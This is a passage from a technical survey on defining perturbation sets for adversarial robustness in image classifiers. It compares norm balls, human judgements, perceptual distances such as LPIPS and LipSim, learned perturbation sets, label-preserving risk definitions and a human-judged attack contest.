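| ℓ₂, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are average percentages of correct answers. At the same distance, people's accuracy on digits could be 97% or 3%, depending on which pixels changed. But both CIFAR-10 distances are large. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about 25 levels, three times the usual limit, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

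Bartoldson and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, allowing changes of up to 8 levels. Their best model classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 that fooled it. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else.

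Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right. This implies that the three judges correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Their accuracy on the clean versions was about 25% higher, so they also mislabelled more than a tenth of those, and the attack doesn't explain all their errors. The judges were also a small and unrepresentative sample, since all three came from the research team. However, the attack was designed to fool the model, and a search aimed at people might find label-changing pictures around many more of the originals.

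Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for changes within a norm limit that would make people see a different digit. They took an MNIST digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label.

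| Attack | Share of images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ₀, about 26 pixels on average in successful cases | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Robustness causes errors on these pictures, because a classifier that keeps the original label is now wrong. One network had a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of test images under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the changes it covers include some that turn an image into a different digit.

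A network can learn this excessive robustness without losing accuracy on ordinary test images. In the number-line example, the points 4 and 6 lay in each other's perturbation sets, which forced a contradiction. But MNIST's digits are centred and tidy, so the training data contain few of the in-between shapes that would expose the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against larger ℓ∞ changes made networks agree less with people on the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

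### Why changing the radius doesn't help

A smaller radius excludes more harmful changes but also more harmless ones. A single radius can separate the two only if every harmless change is smaller than every harmful one. Tramèr and colleagues report an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple produced a Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance of 19. Shifting a full-height edge between black and white by one pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel image gives a distance of 25.9. Any ℓ₂ ball large enough to include the shifted edge is therefore large enough to include the pineapple.

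They also proved that a distance without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If every picture were closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest one.

Norms also fail to predict when people notice a change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural experiment that just-noticeable changes to the same picture differ in size, whereas they would all have the same size under a norm that measured visibility exactly. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm, which cubes the changes where ℓ₂ squares them, came closest to giving them equal sizes, but the sizes still varied considerably.

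### What a score on the ball implies

Let B be the norm ball and U the set of changes people can't see. The two robust risks differ only through examples on which the classifier fails in one set but not the other:

$$R_U(h) = R_B(h) - a + b.$$

Here a is the probability that h makes an error somewhere in B(x) but nowhere in U(x), and b is the probability that it makes an error somewhere in U(x) but nowhere in B(x). The inclusion rule covers the cases where one set contains the other, which makes a or b 0. The 8-level ball appears to fit neither case, so a score on it alone doesn't bound the true risk in either direction.

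The experiments give a rough size for each term if U contains every picture that still shows the labelled object, which is a looser test than invisibility. The ball-trained network of Jordan and colleagues failed on 61.9% of images under 8-level changes and 86.0% under warping, so on at least 24% of all images, warping succeeded where the attack inside the ball had failed. If the warped pictures still show their objects and the attack found every error inside the ball, b is at least 24 points. For the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, the 727 invalid images suggest that a is at most about 7 points, again assuming that the attack found every error. The two models differ, so the numbers can't be combined, but they suggest that leaving out harmless changes can distort a score more than including harmful ones.

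### Choosing a radius by vote

New applications have no conventional norm-ball radius. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In its scenario, an attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier counts them as votes. The noise must not lead voters to think someone has already marked or tampered with the ballot.

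A panel of six US election-security experts reviewed printed examples of six types of attack, each prepared at six strengths. By majority vote, the panel set the limit for imperceptible noise at 16/255 for ℓ∞, 20 for ℓ₁, 2 for ℓ₂ and a single pixel for ℓ₀. The ℓ∞ limit is twice the one for CIFAR-10.

This procedure is better than borrowing a number from another dataset, because the judges know the setting and looked at the printed noise. But they saw only some examples from particular attacks, so their approval can't cover every perturbation in the ball. For example, changing each of a bubble image's 2,000 grey values by 16 levels satisfies the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has a Euclidean length of 2.8, which is above the ℓ₂ limit.

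The choice of limits also affects which attack appears strongest. At the chosen limits and before printing, the ℓ₂ attack cut the four main classifiers' accuracy to 50% or less, while the basic ℓ₀ attack left it at 89% or more. The ℓ₀ attack could change only one pixel, and the panel's next option was ten. Changing five pixels might have been just as hard to see and lowered accuracy further.

### Letting the radius depend on the data

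A single radius is also too crude if some images are much closer to another class than other images are. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different human label, which varies between inputs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) argued that robust regions should be larger in some parts of the data than in others, and Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argued that the definition of robustness should adapt locally to the distribution.

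On the line, for example, each point could be allowed to shift by less than half its distance to the nearest point with the other label. The limits for the points 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 are then 2.5, 2, 1, 1 and 2.5. With these limits, a threshold at 5 has zero robust risk, but no classifier has zero robust risk when every point has a radius of 2.

The drawback is that the perturbation set now depends on the distribution D, which the learner doesn't know. With a fixed radius, the loss on an example depends only on the example and the classifier, but here it also depends on where the other class begins. Suppose the training sample omits the point 6. The nearest point to 4 with the other label is then 9, so the estimated limit for 4 rises from 1 to 2.5. A threshold at 6.5 appears to have zero robust risk, but it mislabels 6 even without perturbation. More data improve the estimate, but the learner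 still can't evaluate the true loss directly.

A limit based on visibility depends on human judgement. Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate limit for each image and noted that, without an automated way to do so, people might have to judge every image. Basing the limit on the distance to another class doesn't solve this, since a picture can change visibly long before it shows something else. Varying the radius also doesn't bring the shifted edge into a small ball, because the ball keeps the same shape.

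### The ball as a necessary test

The best argument for norm balls requires only that the ball lie inside the human set. Jordan and colleagues accept that adding a small enough amount of noise leaves an image indistinguishable from the original, but they deny that all indistinguishable images arise this way. So if the radius is small enough, the ball lies inside the human set, and any classifier that is robust over the human set must also be robust over the ball.

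This makes small balls particularly useful for proving that classifiers are vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) starts from pairs of pictures that look identical to people and formalises this as a small ℓ₂ distance. It proves that, under certain conditions, convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a mid-grey image with 150,528 values, a change of that length, spread evenly, would move each value by about a third of a brightness level, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. If the constant is modest, the proof of vulnerability hardly depends on exactly which changes people can see.

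The argument is weaker at 8 levels because some images in the ball no longer show the labelled object, so a perfect score is neither attainable nor desirable. But when Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their model's accuracy rose only to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. Most of the model's errors in the ball were therefore on images that people could still label.

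## Can a perceptual distance computed by a model define the set?

Norm balls compare images one pixel value at a time, so they can rate a shifted edge as a larger change than a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple. Laidlaw and colleagues started instead from the set they wanted. They wrote d*(x, z) for the true perceptual distance, which is how different two images look to a person, and ε* for the largest distance at which the images are still indistinguishable. The perturbation set is then

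$$U(x) = \{\, z : d^*(x,z) \le \varepsilon^* \,\}.$$

Nobody can compute d*, so this formula can't be used as a test. They therefore replaced d* with a distance d that a neural network computes, and they call the resulting proxy set the neural perceptual threat model.

### SSIM and LPIPS

The best-known older substitute for d* is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It compares small patches at the same position in the two images. If the patches have mean brightness μ_x and μ_z, variances σ_x² and σ_z², and covariance σ_xz, their similarity is

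$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_z + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_z^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xz} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_z^2 + c_2}.$$

The left fraction compares brightness, and the right fraction compares contrast and pattern. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. Averaging over all patches gives the score, which is 1 for identical images.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the activations inside an image-recognition network. Each layer l of such a network produces a grid of w_l by h_l locations, with a list of feature values at each location. Laidlaw and colleagues divide each list by its Euclidean length, which gives the normalised activations ĝ_l(x). They then divide each layer by the square root of its number of locations, so that large grids don't dominate, and join the layers into one long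 vector:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,z) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\|_2.$$

For example, suppose one location has two features, with values (3, 4) for x and (4, 3) for z. Both vectors have length 5, and dividing by it gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the layer has four locations and nothing else in the network differs, the distance is 0.14. If z's values were (6, 8) instead, the distance would be 0, because normalisation discards the overall strength of the response.

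The original LPIPS also multiplies each feature by a weight fitted to human judgements and leaves the distance squared, so the two versions have different scales. Ignoring the weights, a distance of 0.5 in the formula above is 0.25 in the squared version.

The human judgements come from a task in which people see a reference patch and two altered versions and choose the one closer to the reference. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports that two versions of LPIPS score 68.65% and 70.07% at predicting these choices, while SSIM and the ℓ₂ norm score 63%. People average only 73.9% because they often disagree with each other. LPIPS therefore closes between half and two thirds of the gap between SSIM or ℓ₂ and people. But the task measures which of two differences looks larger, not whether a viewer can detect either of them.

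### Attacks and training under an LPIPS limit

It is easy to check whether an image is in the LPIPS set, because this takes one comparison of features. Searching the set is harder than searching a norm ball, because there is no simple formula for the best step or for projection onto the set. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two approximate attacks, which both try to raise a wrong label's score above the correct label's.

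Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats the features as a linear function of the pixels near the current image. Let J be the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each pixel value, and let ∇f be the direction in which the attack's objective grows fastest. Among all steps δ that change the features by at most a fixed amount, the best one satisfies

$$\delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

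The matrix is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the solution with five rounds of a standard iterative method. If a step takes the image outside the set, the attack moves it approximately back to the boundary.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty. It maximises the same objective minus λ · max(0, d(x, z) − ε), which penalises only changes beyond the limit. The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each round that ends outside the set, for up to five rounds.

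Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) alters the training images with a one-round version of LPA that takes less compute. This version skips the final projection, so some images exceed the limit, which matters less in training than in a test. The features can come from a separate AlexNet network or from the classifier itself, in which case the perturbation set changes as the classifier learns.

The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the ℓ₂ attack can make a change of length up to 1, and LPA can move the image by an LPIPS distance of up to 0.5.

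| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

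The "all four" column counts only images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks. PAT with AlexNet features scored higher here than training on the four attacks, although PAT used none of them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a fifth attack based on JPEG compression, the best PAT network scored 32.5%, against 12.3% for training on the ℓ₂ ball. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PAT's higher scores to LPIPS giving similar distances to attacks of similar visibility, so that one limit can cover several kinds of change.

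The gain comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where a model trained using PAT with AlexNet features scores 23 points below an ordinarily trained one. The PAT model also still misclassifies 90.2% of images under LPA, so its robust risk over the LPIPS set is at least 90.2%.

Researchers also dispute how new the unseen attacks were. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that PAT's perturbations have patterns similar to those of ℓ₂ attacks. It also reports that PAT and ℓ₂-trained networks both fall to 0% accuracy under an ℓ₁ attack with a budget of 1,200, enough to turn 400 pixels from black to white. Changes that large may well be visible, so the result is stronger evidence against general robustness than against robustness to invisible changes. Later researchers have also built on PAT. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness to several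 attacks, describes a 2022 method that can be added to PAT and penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on altered versions of the same image.

### How well the distance tracked visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with people's same-or-different judgements of image pairs. The pairs fell into 21 groups, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Across the groups, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with mean LPIPS distance when LPIPS used AlexNet features. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better with the judgements than the ℓ₂ norm did.

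This is good evidence about types of attack but much weaker evidence about single images, because each average covers about 133 pairs and averages out most of the variation between them. Suppose visibility equals the LPIPS distance plus unrelated variation between pairs, and the standard deviation of this variation is four times that of the differences in distance between groups. The correlation would still be 0.94 across group averages but only 0.24 across single pairs.

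Laidlaw and colleagues also found that LPA fooled a classifier on nearly all the photographs where ℓ₂ or warping attacks succeeded. They took this as evidence that the LPIPS set nearly contains the other two. But two attacks can fool the classifier on the same photograph with different alterations, so the overlap doesn't show that one set of alterations contains the other.

### When an optimiser attacks the distance

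Because the distance is itself a neural network, an attacker can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's. The PPGD step, for example, inverts JᵀJ, which makes the step longest in directions where the features barely change. This works as intended only if people also can't see changes in those directions. Otherwise, the attack produces visible changes with a small measured distance.

Kettunen and colleagues found that, near a given image, the squared LPIPS distance grows much faster in some directions than in others. The fastest rate was on average about 112 million times the slowest, so a change in the least sensitive direction must be more than 10,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to produce the same distance.

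They then attacked LPIPS in both directions:

- **Different images that LPIPS rates as close.** They measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph towards an unrelated image without exceeding that distance. Over 30 photographs, the results were about 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were, in Euclidean distance, and looked wildly different from them.
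- **Similar images that LPIPS rates as far apart.** They kept the Euclidean change small, so that it was hard to see, and maximised the LPIPS distance. With one network's features it reached 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset, and with another's 1.74 times.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse other metrics' judgements of which image is more similar to a reference.

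Kettunen and colleagues' repair, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescaling to both images and averages the distance over many transformations. An attacker who knows the method then has to fool the network under all of them. With E-LPIPS, the figure of 16 fell to 3.0, and the largest distance in the other attack fell to 0.63 times the average between photographs. Agreement with human choices stayed at 69.16%. E-LPIPS reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it, and it needs at least 300 evaluations to give an accurate value.

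Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to the distance itself. They attacked the PAT network with AlexNet features, using their new distance instead of LPIPS to limit the changes. Switching distances lowered the network's accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. Both limits were 0.5, but the new distance gives lower values to some of the same changes, so the attacker may simply have had more room to change the images. The paper describes the changes in its example pictures as invisible, but a fair comparison would need limits that allow changes people find equally visible.

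### Distances with provable bounds

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a better attack. A Lipschitz bound does. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x) - f(z)\| \le L\,\|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x, z.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is known, a single run of the network is enough to certify a classifier's robustness at a given input.

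Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a distance with a constant of 1. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, a distance that combines three large image networks, and scaled its output f(x) to length 1. The distance is one minus the inner product of the two outputs. If an attacker adds δ to x, the distance to any fixed image z changes by

$$|\langle f(x+\delta) - f(x),\, f(z)\rangle| \le \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

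The first inequality holds because f(z) has length 1, and the second because the network's constant is 1.

They tested both distances on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference. An attack altered the reference to make the distance disagree with people. The table gives the percentage of choices on which they still agreed:

| Euclidean length of the attack | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
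|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LipSim | 85.58 | 82.89 | 79.82 | 72.20 | 61.84 |

LipSim loses more than 10 points of agreement with people on unaltered images. Its scores under attack are not guarantees, and the proven figures are much lower. A version tuned for robustness agrees with people on 82.89% of unaltered cases, but the proof covers 66.39% of cases against changes of length 36/255 and 23.46% against changes of length 108/255. The larger change, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each value by less than a third of a brightness level.

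The guarantee also bounds the distance only from above, so a small Euclidean change can't produce a large distance, but a visible change can still produce a small one. A function that gives every pair of images a distance of 0 satisfies the bound but is useless. Ruling out such functions would require a lower bound on the distance between images that look different, and proving one would require the missing d*. The upper bound also depends on the Euclidean norm, so it barely limits the distance for a shifted edge, which is a large change in that norm.

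Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that making a distance more robust can also make it agree more with people. They trained the image features of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to stay almost the same under changes of up to 4 levels. For one version of the network, agreement with people on NIGHTS rose from 85.1% to 91.1%, and agreement under an attack of that size rose from 0% to 71.8%.

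The improvement was much smaller on BAPPS, the dataset of distorted patches used to tune LPIPS, where agreement under attack rose from 0% to only 20.3%. BAPPS is closer to the question of what people can see because it tests distortions of the same patch, whereas NIGHTS tests similarity in properties such as pose, shape and the number of objects. The robustness was also measured empirically, without a formal guarantee.

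Some recent work no longer treats a low LPIPS distance as evidence that a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports a mean LPIPS of 0.09 (standard deviation 0.07) for changes of up to 8 levels, and does not call them imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean of 0.067 for its 8-level attack and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. LPIPS therefore hardly distinguishes the two, although the attack is visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

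*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality measures because individual measures can disagree and can be attacked. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) lowers the LPIPS distance of its attacks by capping the change to each value, but acknowledges that this doesn't directly show that people would notice the perturbations less. Using several measures makes an accidental error less likely, but it doesn't replace a test with people, because an attacker can optimise against all the measures together.

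### Learning the set from example pairs

Another approach is to learn the set from examples of allowed changes. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter start with pairs of an image and an altered version of it, such as the same scene under different lighting. They train a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers v, called a latent code, and alters x in a way that depends on v.

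The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder sees both images in a pair and proposes a range of codes for the change between them. A prior network sees only x and predicts which codes are plausible, as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The generator then tries to rebuild the altered image from x and a code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises differences between the encoder's codes and the prior's prediction. The learned perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from a ball of codes around the prior's mean:

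$$U_g(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\; x) : \|u\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

This reverses the difficulty of the LPIPS set. An attacker can search the ball of codes with standard ℓ₂ methods, and every code in it produces a member of the set. Testing whether a given picture belongs to the set is harder, because it requires searching for a code that reproduces the picture, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such code exists.

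Wong and Kolter require two properties of a learned set. The *necessary subset* property requires the set to contain a close approximation of each real altered image. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires real altered images to have a high probability when codes are drawn at random from the ball, so that random samples are useful as training data. Wong and Kolter prove that good enough training yields both properties for the pairs in question, with error bounds that depend on how well the model rebuilds images and how closely the encoder and prior agree. They caution that the approximation error of such models may not reach zero.

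In one experiment, they learned a set from 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including blur and fog, and compared adversarial training over that set with ordinary training on the corrupted images. Under attacks within the learned set at a radius of 3.9, accuracy was 66.1% with adversarial training and 37.2% with ordinary training. At a radius of 10.2, it was 55.6% and 17.8%. The adversarially trained network classified 94.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on clean images. In another experiment, they used photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions to train networks that label materials. At the largest radius, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%.

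These gains are for changes that people can see but should ignore, and the method is less suited to invisible changes. The average approximation error for the corruptions was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical mismatch is about 18 levels per value, which would be too coarse to represent a set of changes of 8 levels or less.

The two properties also don't keep unwanted images out. A set that contains every possible picture has the necessary subset property. Sufficient likelihood discourages sets in which real changes are rare, but it still allows a few codes to produce a picture of something else. The set can miss real changes too. The radius of 10.2 is the 75th percentile of the codes for the observed changes, so a quarter of those codes lie outside it. The pairs come from ordinary corruptions and lighting, so they provide no direct evidence about changes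 an attacker might design.

### From average agreement to a worst case

Human ratings support LPIPS and its successors, but they measure average agreement over chosen pairs of images, whereas robust risk depends on the worst member of each set. Suppose every photograph has a million possible alterations and a distance misjudges one alteration of each. The distance then agrees with people on 99.9999% of pairs. Suppose also that the classifier fails only on the misjudged alterations. If these are invisible but outside the proxy set, the true robust risk is 1 and the measured risk is 0. If they are visible but inside the proxy set, the true risk is 0 and the measured risk is 1.

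To bound the true risk on both sides, the inclusion rule needs an inner limit α and an outer limit β such that, for every pair of images,

$$d(x,z) \le \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; d^*(x,z) \le \varepsilon^* \;\Rightarrow\; d(x,z) \le \beta.$$

A single counterexample can refute a claim about every pair, but no average can prove one. The attacks by Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS has no useful limits. Images that look very different can be as close in LPIPS as a photograph and its slightly noisy copy, so α would have to be smaller than that distance. If the nearly identical images in their other attack count as indistinguishable, β would have to exceed the average distance between unrelated photographs, and the outer set would contain a large share of all photographs.

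Human ratings can still give a lower bound on the true robust risk if people judge the alterations the attack produces. For example, if an attack guided by LPIPS fools a classifier on 90% of photographs, and people judge 60% of the successful alterations imperceptible under a specified test, the true robust risk is at least 54%, apart from sampling error. The distance is used only to find candidate alterations, so its errors can weaken the bound but not invalidate it. The same procedure can't give an upper bound, because the attack may miss other alterations that would fool the classifier and pass the test.

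## What changes when the set is defined by meaning instead of visibility?

Norm balls and perceptual distances are both attempts to capture changes that people can't see, but real attackers rarely need to be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only with undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. They classified attackers by the constraint their inputs must meet:

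| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get the stream past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine | A banned person wears a disguise that fools face-recognition cameras without alerting the guards |
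| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | A spammer designs an image that delivers an advertisement and evades the spam filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed and don't mind visible cropping. Subtlety can still help an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an attack may succeed without it. Researchers often motivate their work with subtle changes to a stop sign that make self-driving cars misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier. Even the ballot-printer attack described earlier needs only noise that voters take for ordinary printing, since they have no clean copy of the ballot to compare.

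A spammer or a phone thief doesn't start from a given input x, so the perturbation set depends only on the label. If V_y contains every admissible input whose correct label is y, then U(x) = V_y for every example labelled y. A classifier that gets one admissible picture of a bird wrong therefore has a robust loss of 1 on every bird. With two classes, a classifier's robust risk can only be 0, the fraction of examples in one class, or 1.

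### Requiring the same label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define the set with a reference labeller g, such as a person, who assigns a label to every input. They keep the norm limit and add the condition that the label stays the same:

$$U_g(x) = \{\, z : \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon,\; g(z) = g(x) \,\}.$$

A chain of such changes can never lead from one label to another, so the contradiction with the grey patches disappears.

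Researchers can also keep the whole ball and change what counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. With c(x) for the correct label of x, an altered input z counts as an error under each definition when:

- **Prediction change:** h(z) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(z) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the original's correct label. This is the usual robust loss.
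- **Error region:** h(z) ≠ c(z), so the answer is wrong for z itself.

The five points on the line show how much these definitions can differ. The radius is 2, and the correct label is 1 for points at 5 or above and 0 for points below 5. The last column gives the usual robust loss over U_g instead of the whole ball.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Same label required |
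|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 4.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Threshold at 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The threshold at 5 is correct everywhere, but the corrupted-instance definition gives it a risk of 0.4, because the points 4 and 6 can each move to a point with a different correct label. By that measure it is worse than the threshold at 6.5, which mislabels the unaltered point 6. Prediction change gives a perfect score to a classifier that ignores its input. The last two columns differ for the threshold at 4.5. The point 6 can move to 4.7, which this classifier wrongly labels 1, but 4.7 isn't in U_g(6) because its correct label is 0.

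Suggala and colleagues argue that the usual definition creates an illusory trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They prove that if g is the most accurate classifier possible, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of their adversarial risk gives an equally accurate classifier. The usual definition gives the same result if almost no input lies within ε of one with a different label. On the line, this requires a radius below 1.

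Their adversarial risk leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, whereas *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts them as errors with a perturbation of zero. For the threshold at 6.5, counting them alone raises the risk from 0 to 0.2.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, and their work on strings of random bits shows why. Suppose the correct label is 1 when two particular bits are both 1, but the learned classifier outputs 1 only when those two bits and 18 others are all 1. By their formula, an attacker must flip 10 bits on average to change the classifier's output, so it appears robust. But flipping about one bit on average is enough to make it wrong, because the correct label becomes 1 while the output stays at 0.

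The drawback is that someone has to label z. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) says the error-region definition typically can't be measured, because altered inputs usually have no labels. U_g has the same problem, because an exact test of whether two inputs share a label would amount to a perfect classifier, as would the ideal distance that Tramèr and colleagues considered.

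People may also be unable to label an image. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that many looked like coloured noise, without changing the attacked network's prediction. At a Euclidean distance of 16, a separate network recognised only 48.5% of them. Borji could not collect large-scale human data and relied on such networks and a pilot study with five people. An image that people can't identify lies outside U_g, so a classifier is not penalised for confidently labelling noise.

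### A jury as a membership test

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with people as the reference labellers. Defenders submit a model that labels each image "bird", "bicycle" or "don't know". Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any image. A single unambiguous bird labelled "bicycle", or the reverse, defeats the model, so the contest's criterion matches the all-or-nothing risk over V_y. A defender whose model is undefeated for 90 days wins the main prize. The rules also require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that a model can't win by answering "don't know" to everything.

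At least three people judge whether each submitted image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. For each question, they choose from "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two less certain answers. A "definitely" also means that the judge is confident no other judge will give the opposite answer. The image is valid only if all the judges answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also be real and fully visible, and it must fill at least half the picture.

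Unanimity matters because most of an attacker's images may be invalid. Suppose a team submits 1,000 images that its target model labels "bicycle", and only 50 are unambiguous birds. If a single judge approves 90% of the valid images and 5% of the others, the approved images will include 45 valid ones and about 48 invalid ones. Three such judges who err independently and must all agree would approve almost no invalid images, but they would also miss about 14 of the 50 valid ones. In practice the judges' errors may not be independent, since an attacker can look for pictures that mislead all of them in the same way.

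The unanimous jury is therefore close to an inner proxy. A confirmed mistake is strong evidence of a real failure, but 90 days without one doesn't prove that the model makes none. The rules also exclude partly hidden birds, toy birds and drawings, so a model could get all of these wrong and still win.

Because judging is slow, Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to 10 attacks a day. Over 90 days, one team could still submit 900 images, which would require at least 2,700 assessments. Defenders could appeal against a verdict, and a review board could order more assessments or overrule the jury. The board would also check every submitted image before awarding the main prize. Its decisions can settle disputes, but they are still human judgements about what counts as unambiguous.

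### Meaning in text

A reader can always tell two different texts apart by comparing them letter by letter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes four kinds of constraint on the altered text: it may have to keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or not look altered. Which of these apply depends on the attacker's purpose.

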